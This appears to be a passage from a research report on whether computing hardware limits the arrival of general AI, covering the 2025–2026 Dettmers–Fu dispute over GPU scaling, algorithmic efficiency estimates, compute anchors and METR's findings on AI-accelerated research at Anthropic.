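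Doing a tenth of the world's paid work would take far more chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that it would take 250 million AI systems. If each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought would most likely be enough, together they would need 625 million H100-equivalents, more than 1.5 times the projected world stock in 2030. If each needs 1e18 FLOP/s, they would need 625 billion. From its projected 2030 level, the world stock would reach 625 billion in about 8 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in about 17 years if it grew 1.55-fold a year.

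## The dispute over whether GPUs still improve, 2025–2026

Forecasts of future computing power usually assume that each new generation of chips does more for the same money. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued that this has stopped being true. By then he was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and his new case about chips did not depend on his 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power. Its main steps are:

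1. Moving data costs more than calculating with it.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per dollar in about 2018. Later gains came from features that chipmakers can add only once, and these have nearly run out.
3. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply that growth, so costs must now rise exponentially instead.
4. Developers therefore have one or two years left in which they can improve models by using more computation.

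Dettmers defines AGI as a system that can do everything people do, including physical work. Part of his case is that robots will have little effect because data from the physical world costs too much to collect. That part does not apply to a general AI that does only intellectual work, but the four steps about chips do.

### Why memory holds a chip back

A processor keeps the data it needs next in small memories called caches, and the rest in larger memories further away. *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU* (2024) describes a pyramid of memories in which the larger ones are cheaper but slower. Dettmers points out that the caches on one chip all use the same technology, so the larger ones are slower because data has to travel further.

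A flat memory with four times as many cells is twice as wide, so signals travel up to twice as far. Doubling the length of a plain wire doubles both its resistance and the charge it must carry, which makes the delay four times as long. Engineers can add amplifiers along the wire, but these use energy. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do little for the wires. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area, and that a company could easily build a chip capable of 1e19 FLOP/s but could not keep it supplied with data.

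The effect is largest when a model is generating text. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. One H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory and must read every parameter to produce a token, which takes 21 milliseconds. In that time it could do about 4e13 operations, but one token needs only 1.4e11, so the arithmetic circuits are busy 0.3 percent of the time. If the chip serves 100 users together, it can read the parameters once for all of them, and utilisation rises to about 33 percent, though the time spent reading each user's conversation lowers that figure. This is why Dettmers thinks large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users.

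Serving more people does not make each answer arrive sooner. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, says in StationLM's *Reiner Pope* that the delay cannot be shorter than the time needed to read the parameters, and that high-bandwidth memory is "not getting hugely better". Hennessy (2026) says in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that a chip with many tasks can work on one while it waits for another's data, but that this does not increase the amount of data that memory can deliver each second.

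### Gains that come only once

Dettmers lists six features that chipmakers can add only once: 16-bit numbers; tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in one step; high-bandwidth memory; a unit that fetches blocks of data while the rest of the chip works; 8-bit numbers; and 4-bit numbers.

Using half as many bits per number halves the memory a model occupies and the time the chip needs to read it. It also shrinks the multiplier circuits, whose size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits because they combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. On recent Nvidia chips, each halving between 16 bits and 4 has about doubled peak speed. But there are only five halvings between 32 bits and one, and a developer who has gone from 32 bits to 4 has already used three.

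Loss of accuracy may end the move to fewer bits sooner. Four bits can represent 16 different values, three bits eight and two bits only four. Current formats represent a model's numbers more accurately by dividing them into small blocks, each with its own scale, but going below four bits is still a worse trade. With a fixed amount of memory, moving from eight bits to four makes room for twice as many parameters, which is usually worth the lost precision. Moving from four to three makes room for only a third more and halves the number of values. In Dettmers's experiments on running models at different precisions, about four bits was best. He expects any further change to save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, says that he left this research in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing.

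Moving to four bits does seem to work. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4 lowered its score from 85 to 84 on one test and from 81 to 80 on another, and raised it from 89 to 91 on a third. Training a 405-billion-parameter model was 1.9 times as fast. These figures come from the company that sells the chips. They also suggest that little room remains for further gains, because a rival 4-bit format needed 36 percent more training data to reach the same loss, which would reduce a 1.9-fold speedup to about 1.4-fold.

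### Exponential costs

Dettmers argues that each equal step of improvement in any system takes exponentially more resources. He compares AI with particle physics, where experiments that cost billions have mostly ruled out theories. Related ideas also overlap, so a second improvement to the same part of a model adds less than the first.

For language models, the claim about resources fits the finding that each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent. If developers increase computation tenfold every two years and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, each increase costs about five times as much as the last, or ten times as much if chips stop improving.

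Training costs were already growing exponentially while chips were still improving. Epoch AI estimates the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Dettmers describes a stall in chip improvement as a change from linear costs to exponential ones, but it would make the existing growth steeper, so budgets would run out sooner.

He also mentions that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese developers, have come close to the leading models with far fewer resources. He means this as a warning to companies that have spent heavily on data centres, because better software could erase their advantage. But better software also lowers R, so if a small developer can match a large one by improving its methods, a shortage of chips is less likely to keep general AI from starting.

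His biological comparison has a similar weakness. Dettmers argues that human brains cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains, and that digital computers are approaching the same kind of limit. Unlike a brain, which depends on what one body can eat, a data centre can draw power from several power stations.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and inference is often below 10 percent. He also argued that existing models are weak evidence about the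 newest hardware because developers trained them on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had begun to have an effect.

*How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives another estimate of that model's training utilisation, about 37 percent. The two estimates probably use different peak speeds. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3e24 FLOP. Dividing by the 2.66 million chip-hours of its main training run gives 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip. This is 35 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. Since DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8 bits, the lower figure is the better guide to the room for improvement.

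Fu's starting figures and Nvidia's numbers for the newer chips are enough to calculate the unused capacity. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, is about 2.3 times as fast in the same number format.

| Change from DeepSeek-V3's training run | Gain |
|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 20 to 40 percent | 2 |
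| Training uses 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 1.9 |
| B200s replace H800s | 2.3 |
| 100,000 chips replace 2,048 | 49 |
| All four together | about 430 |

A run of the same length would then reach about 1.4e27 FLOP. Most of the increase comes from buying more chips, and the largest developers had already done much of that. Grok 4 took about 150 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, so the improved run would be less than three times as large as Grok 4's. The first three changes make each chip about nine times as productive, which answers Dettmers more directly.

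Crossing a threshold does not require endless improvement, so this ninefold gain could matter even if, as Dettmers could reply, developers can make it only once. The hypothetical 1e29 FLOP run from earlier in the report would cost $870 billion on chips that use 16-bit numbers, but about $140 billion with 4-bit training on B200s at $40,000 each and the same 40 percent utilisation.

Further gains may come from designing models and chips together. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that separate doublings can combine into a hundredfold improvement. That would take almost seven doublings with no overlap between them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a partial example. It describes how the model's developers dealt with limited memory and slow links by compressing the model's record of earlier text, using only some of its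 parameters for each token and training with 8-bit numbers. However, two methods that each halve the data read from memory make a model four times as fast only if memory is still the bottleneck after the first is applied.

Fu and Dettmers discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling*. They agreed that AI's usefulness and its spread through the economy are important. Fu thought that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, could already help with work as difficult as writing GPU kernels. Dettmers had written earlier that month that agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text. Both said the benefits of agents depend on how people direct them.

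Dettmers also expects people to keep choosing what agents work on, because there will never be enough GPUs for agents to do everything at once. That shortage would limit how many systems can run, even after someone had built a general AI.

### What the chips show

Whether GPUs have improved since 2018 depends on which kind of arithmetic one measures. The figures below are peak speeds from Nvidia's specifications for its main data-centre chips. They exclude the higher speeds that Nvidia quotes for data containing many zeros.

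| Chip | Billion 32-bit operations per joule | Billion 16-bit operations per joule, with tensor cores | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 52 | 420 | 0.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 49 | 780 | 2.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 96 | 1,410 | 3.4 |
| B200 (2024) | 75 | 2,250 | 8.0 |

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, efficiency rose by only about 40 percent in seven years, which fits Dettmers's claim. In 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, it rose 5.4-fold, or 27 percent a year. The 16-bit figure matters more here because developers use that arithmetic to train models. The V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, so adding those features cannot explain the later gain.

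A B200 using 4-bit numbers does about 22 times as many operations per joule as a V100 using 16-bit numbers. The smaller number format accounts for a factor of four, and all other changes account for the remaining factor of 5.4.

Performance per dollar is harder to measure because Nvidia can change its prices and margins. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* combined datasets of 223 and 413 GPUs, but these date from 2018 and 2019 and mostly cover earlier chips. For later chips, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reported that performance per dollar rose 2.1-fold from A100 to H100 systems. This gain reflects a 3.2-fold increase in speed. That increase matches the ratio of the two chips' 16-bit speeds, so it did not come from a new number format.

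The B200 would beat a $30,000 H100 on 16-bit speed per dollar at any price below about $68,000. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000, which would give the B200 1.7 to 2.3 times the H100's speed per dollar. By these figures, performance per dollar did not peak in 2018.

The B200's design gives Dettmers a better argument. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon, while an H100 has one, and the 16-bit speed of each piece rose by only about 14 percent. Most of the improvement came from using more silicon, along with 43 percent more power. Nvidia reports that its later Blackwell Ultra chips multiply grids of numbers seven times as fast as the previous generation. Much of that gain appears to come from using 4-bit floating-point numbers, since Blackwell was the company's first design with built-in support for them.

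Memory has also improved, but more slowly than arithmetic. From the V100 to the B200, memory speed rose about ninefold while 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 18-fold. A program must therefore do about twice as many operations per byte to keep the chip busy, which partly supports the first step of Dettmers's argument.

### How much energy a calculation needs

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a conventional computer uses. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the memory's entropy (a measure of disorder) falls. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, so the computer must give off some heat. The minimum, known as the Landauer limit, is

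E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9e-21 joules per bit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below it, but ordinary chips erase bits constantly.

Real transistors cannot come close to this limit. One that switched with so little energy would often flip by accident, and charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu accounted for both in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency for the current type of transistor was 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the processors of the time. At that efficiency, each operation would still use more than 70,000 times the Landauer minimum for one bit.

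At 27 percent a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 22 years. The 200-fold estimate describes what transistors could physically do, and manufacturers might find the last part of the improvement too expensive. But it doesn't support the claim that chips have already reached a physical limit.

The speed of a single chip may stop rising much earlier. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about the size of a silicon atom, and forecasts that GPUs of the current type will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 32-bit FLOP/s. A B200 does about 7.5e13, so the forecast allows a further 1.3- to 13-fold gain. The low end is close to Dettmers's view, but the high end would allow several more generations of improvement.

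### One or two more years

Dettmers published his forecast in December 2025, so the period he gave ends between December 2026 and December 2027. He also expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. He still thought high-bandwidth memory could get faster and packaging could raise yields and lower costs.

Nvidia began shipping Rubin, its next generation of GPUs, in August 2026. It had announced that Rubin would be 3.3 times as fast as Blackwell with 8-bit numbers. The gain with 16-bit numbers is probably closer to double, because the 3-nanometre process fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area and better efficiency may allow a clock speed up to 1.4 times as high. Nvidia also lists a memory speed of 22 terabytes a second, against 8 for the B200, a much larger improvement than Pope's remark suggests. How much Rubin lowers the cost of computation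 depends on its price and power use.

Developers are using up the gains from storing numbers with fewer bits. In its report on the first 43 days of DeepSeek V4, SemiAnalysis tested a version of the 2026 model that stores much of its network in 4-bit numbers and uses 8-bit numbers for attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. A developer who has already made this change cannot gain from it again, so the generation after Rubin will be a harder test of Dettmers's argument about one-time gains.

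Leading models continued to improve in 2026, but this is weak evidence that more computation was the reason. As of mid-year, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, and better methods may account for much of the progress.

There is stronger evidence that larger runs remain physically possible. One estimate in the discussion of *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* has Anthropic's computing power growing from just over one gigawatt at the end of 2025 to about three a year later. If Microsoft's Fairwater site is fully running by September 2027, as Epoch AI expected, a 100-day run there could use about 34 times as much computation as Grok 4 and finish before Dettmers's later deadline. Paying for such a run could still be a problem. Hennessy estimates that demand for computation is growing fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs, and he doubts that simply scaling existing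 models will lead to AGI.

If chips stopped improving after Rubin but the area of AI silicon made each year kept growing by 30% a year, yearly production of computing power would still rise tenfold in about nine years. The 30% figure is a guess at the long-run rate, taken from the discussion of Nesov's forecast.

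## Whether the threshold has already been reached, 2026

If developers already have enough computing power for a first general AI, a future stall in chips cannot keep one from starting. Nobody will know R, the computation that a first general AI needs, until somebody builds one. Until then, we can compare the old estimates of R with the machines now running, and look at what the latest systems can do. The estimates have to be adjusted before that comparison, because they assumed the methods of their time.

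### How better methods lower the requirement

A developer who finds a better network design or cleaner training data can get the same result from a smaller training run on the same chips. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained from a given amount of computation. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, it has the same effect as owning more hardware. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, the requirement after t years is

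R(t) = R(0) ÷ g^t.

If the compute required falls threefold each year, a task that needs 1e28 FLOP today would need about 4e25 in five years, because 3^5 is 243. At the prices of the hypothetical chips used earlier, the hardware cost would fall from $87 billion to about $360 million, even if chips did not improve.

The usual figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted standard collections of text. It assumed that errors fall in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and that better methods have the same effect as a steady yearly increase in both. On the best fit, the computation needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The paper covered only pre-training,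 in which a model learns to predict text, and left out the later training that teaches it to reason or carry out tasks.

Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The median line implied that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 each year, and a weighted average implied a factor of 60.

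The table applies these rates to the 1e28 FLOP example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* provides the figures for Ho, Denain and colleagues, as well as Anson Ho's personal guess.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | 1e28 FLOP after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 4e25 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 (2 to 50) | 1.3e24 |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 1e23 |
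| MIRI, median | 16 | 1e22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.3e19 |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it would mean training a frontier system of 2026 or later with about a six-hundredth of the computation that OpenAI used for ImageGPT in 2020. Fitting lines to a handful of models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and scored about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI notes that this would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The MIRI researcher's own guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

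The higher figures also describe catching up with capabilities that another model already has, which a developer can do by training a small model on a large model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. Developers of the first general AI will have no existing one to train it on, so the higher figures probably overstate how fast the computation it requires is falling.

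Running costs seem to have fallen at a similar pace. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. This supports the earlier calculation that an expensive general AI could become affordable within a decade or so if the trend continued.

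### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements save little computation in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from small models and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same error. Most improvements raised training efficiency by a factor of less than two. All of them together raised it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

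Much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older design for processing text, with the transformer, which GPT-3 and its successors use. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16. Gundlach and colleagues extended such trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. The exact figures are uncertain because their largest experiments used about 1e18 FLOP and they extrapolated the results to about 1e23.

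If they are right, a stall in chips would slow progress more than the formula for R suggests. Developers whose training runs stopped growing would no longer get the extra efficiency gains that come with scale, so R would fall more slowly. In Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, efficiency at a fixed model size and amount of data improves only about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 1e28 FLOP task would still need about 1e27 FLOP after five years.

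The objection has less force against the claim that existing hardware is already enough. A first general AI would probably need a very large training run, and transformers save the most in such runs. Part of the gain may also come from better data, which may help even if training runs stop growing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's training a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds it implausible that better designs alone would explain this and thinks much of it came from better training data.

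### Existing machines and the old estimates

New Carlisle, one of the world's largest AI data centres, can do about 2.8e20 FLOP/s at 40 percent utilisation. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is right, it could run 280,000 general AIs at human speed. On Dettmers's 2015 estimate, it could run one at a quarter of human speed. Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiological model would run 36 times slower than a brain, and their model with chemistry 36,000 times slower. Inference often runs at less than 10 percent utilisation, which would reduce the number of AIs or their speed at least fourfold in each case.

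Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. New Carlisle has enough computing speed to run 280 of Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking networks, each of which needs 8,000 terabytes of storage. That speed equals about 700,000 H100s, which would hold 56,000 terabytes, enough for only seven networks. A simple program would also have to read all 8,000 terabytes of a network a thousand times a second. That is more than three times as fast as all the chips together could read, so even one network would run at less than a third of human speed. A better program could read only the synapses that had just received a signal, which at the firing rates Carlsmith used would be at most a thousandth of them at each step.

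Memory and connections are also improving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Existing data centres can probably run at least one general AI, though perhaps slowly, unless it has to reproduce the electrical or chemical details of neurons.

Training is the harder test. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. This is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which states that the largest runs have probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP.

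| Estimate of training computation | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 1e24 | 1/500 |
| A brain's computation over 18 years (Carey) | 5.7e26 | About the same |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, median | 1e27 | 2 times |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, lowest | 1e30 | 2,000 times |
| Cotra's shortest-horizon anchor | 1e31 | 20,000 times |
| Cotra's genome anchor | 1e33 | 2 million times |
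| Cotra's longest-horizon anchor | 1e38 | 200 billion times |

Developers have therefore reached the estimates that compare training with a human upbringing, or could with a 100-day run at New Carlisle. They are still far below the estimates that assume a brain-sized model trained with 2020 methods.

Six years of better methods may have closed much of that gap. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, the shortest-horizon anchor has fallen from 1e31 to about 1.4e28 FLOP, slightly less than a 100-day run at Microsoft's Fairwater site could supply once complete. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year, the anchor is now 2e26, less than half of Grok 4's total training compute. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, it is still 6e29, about three times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Whether the hardware is sufficient on this estimate depends mostly on which rate is right.

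If both the anchor and the sixfold rate were right, a developer could already have trained a general AI with less computation than Grok 4 took. Nobody has, so either the anchor is too low, the measured gains do not carry over to new abilities, or developers have not found the right way to use the computation. Even with sixfold gains, the longest-horizon anchor would remain at about 2e33 FLOP, far more than any existing or planned site could perform.

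### What the systems of 2026 can do

A system close to general AI would be the best evidence that R is low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions.

The second result depends on whether the model can keep its reasoning between moves. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could and 62.7 percent on the standard test, which removes the reasoning after every move. People solve essentially all the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not consider the higher score proof of general AI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. On AutomationBench,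 which tests whether a system can carry out a whole office workflow, Astra scored 41.4 percent.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, leaving too few failures to show where its abilities ended.

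METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models' new horizon is about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a year of human work in about 20 months. But METR's own update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also says in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

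Time horizons are also weak evidence of how well models do work that nobody can score automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and few scarce resources, and that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group. The November update partly addresses the complaint about realism, and models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

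Hong (2026) got a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities. On this evidence, no public system yet does most of the intellectual work people do. The failures do not show whether the missing ability requires more computation or a better method.

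### AI systems in AI research

If AI can improve its own methods, R could fall quickly even if the supply of chips stays the same. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its models did not yet speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks to examine its internal data. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

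The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen 1.9-fold, and that METR was confident faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

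The evidence has serious gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

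Even a modest acceleration would matter for R. Suppose a developer's training computation used to grow fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, equivalent to 15-fold growth in computation. If test scores rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase, raising them 1.9 times as fast requires about 170-fold growth a year (15^1.9). With computation still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to rise about 34-fold a year, or about sevenfold at the bottom of METR's range. These figures apply only to the kinds of tasks in the index, and METR's tests of judgment suggest that other abilities are improving more slowly.

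The evidence from OpenAI is more limited. The company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. That is a large rise in output, but writing code is only part of research.

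Whether such gains become self-reinforcing depends on how much progress additional research brings. In the usual model, doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 0.7, efficiency is multiplied by only 1.6, and each round of improvement contributes less to the next. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and R could collapse within a few years. Some published estimates of r are below 1 and others are above it.

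Chips affect this process too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) represents the number of effective AI researchers as

N = K × C^γ,

where K is the computing power available to run them, C is their capability and γ is how much greater capability adds to each one's contribution. If K stops growing, only better models can add to N. Researchers also need chips for experiments, since some methods work well in small models and fail in large ones. Anson Ho therefore thinks computing power would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, though he gives about a 15 percent chance to five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains in a single year. Epoch AI has also published an analysis by Phil Trammell which argues that millions of AI researchers might be unable to divide their work and combine the results efficiently.

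### Enough hardware, more hardware or another approach

Some researchers think the hardware for an early general AI already exists and only the software is missing. Carlsmith's central estimate supports this view, and so do the gains that better methods have produced without more computation. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although training it took about the same amount of computation. The computing power of 2020 could therefore have supported a better model than anyone then knew how to make. However, developers in 2025 had five more years of experience, much of it gained from larger models, so the comparison does not prove that they could have found the better methods without more hardware.

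Others think a first general AI still requires more computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that advances in the best models came mainly from training computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. For modest levels of capability, however, the computation required fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This suggests that better methods do more to reduce the computation needed for existing abilities than to create new ones. Training models to reason may also be worthwhile only in models much larger than GPT-2. If so, developers need large machines to discover the right method as well as to use it.

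Some recent evidence counts against this view. GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI observed early in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Even if general AI requires more computation, the supply is still growing, so this requirement would only delay general AI unless R exceeds what developers can ever build.

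Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, rejects the premise both camps share. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size, because they learn mainly from text and do not acquire a good enough model of the physical world. The weak results on judgment are consistent with his view, but the rapid gains in mathematics and programming show that the present approach can still produce abilities many people doubted it could.

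LeCun's position does not support the hardware-bottleneck argument. If language models fail on any amount of hardware, more chips would not fix them, and nobody knows how much computation a different approach would need. A 100-day training run at Fairwater, using 34 times the computation of Grok 4, would partly test his position. A large improvement in judgment from scale alone would be evidence against LeCun, but a lack of improvement would not show whether the model needed a better method or an even larger run.
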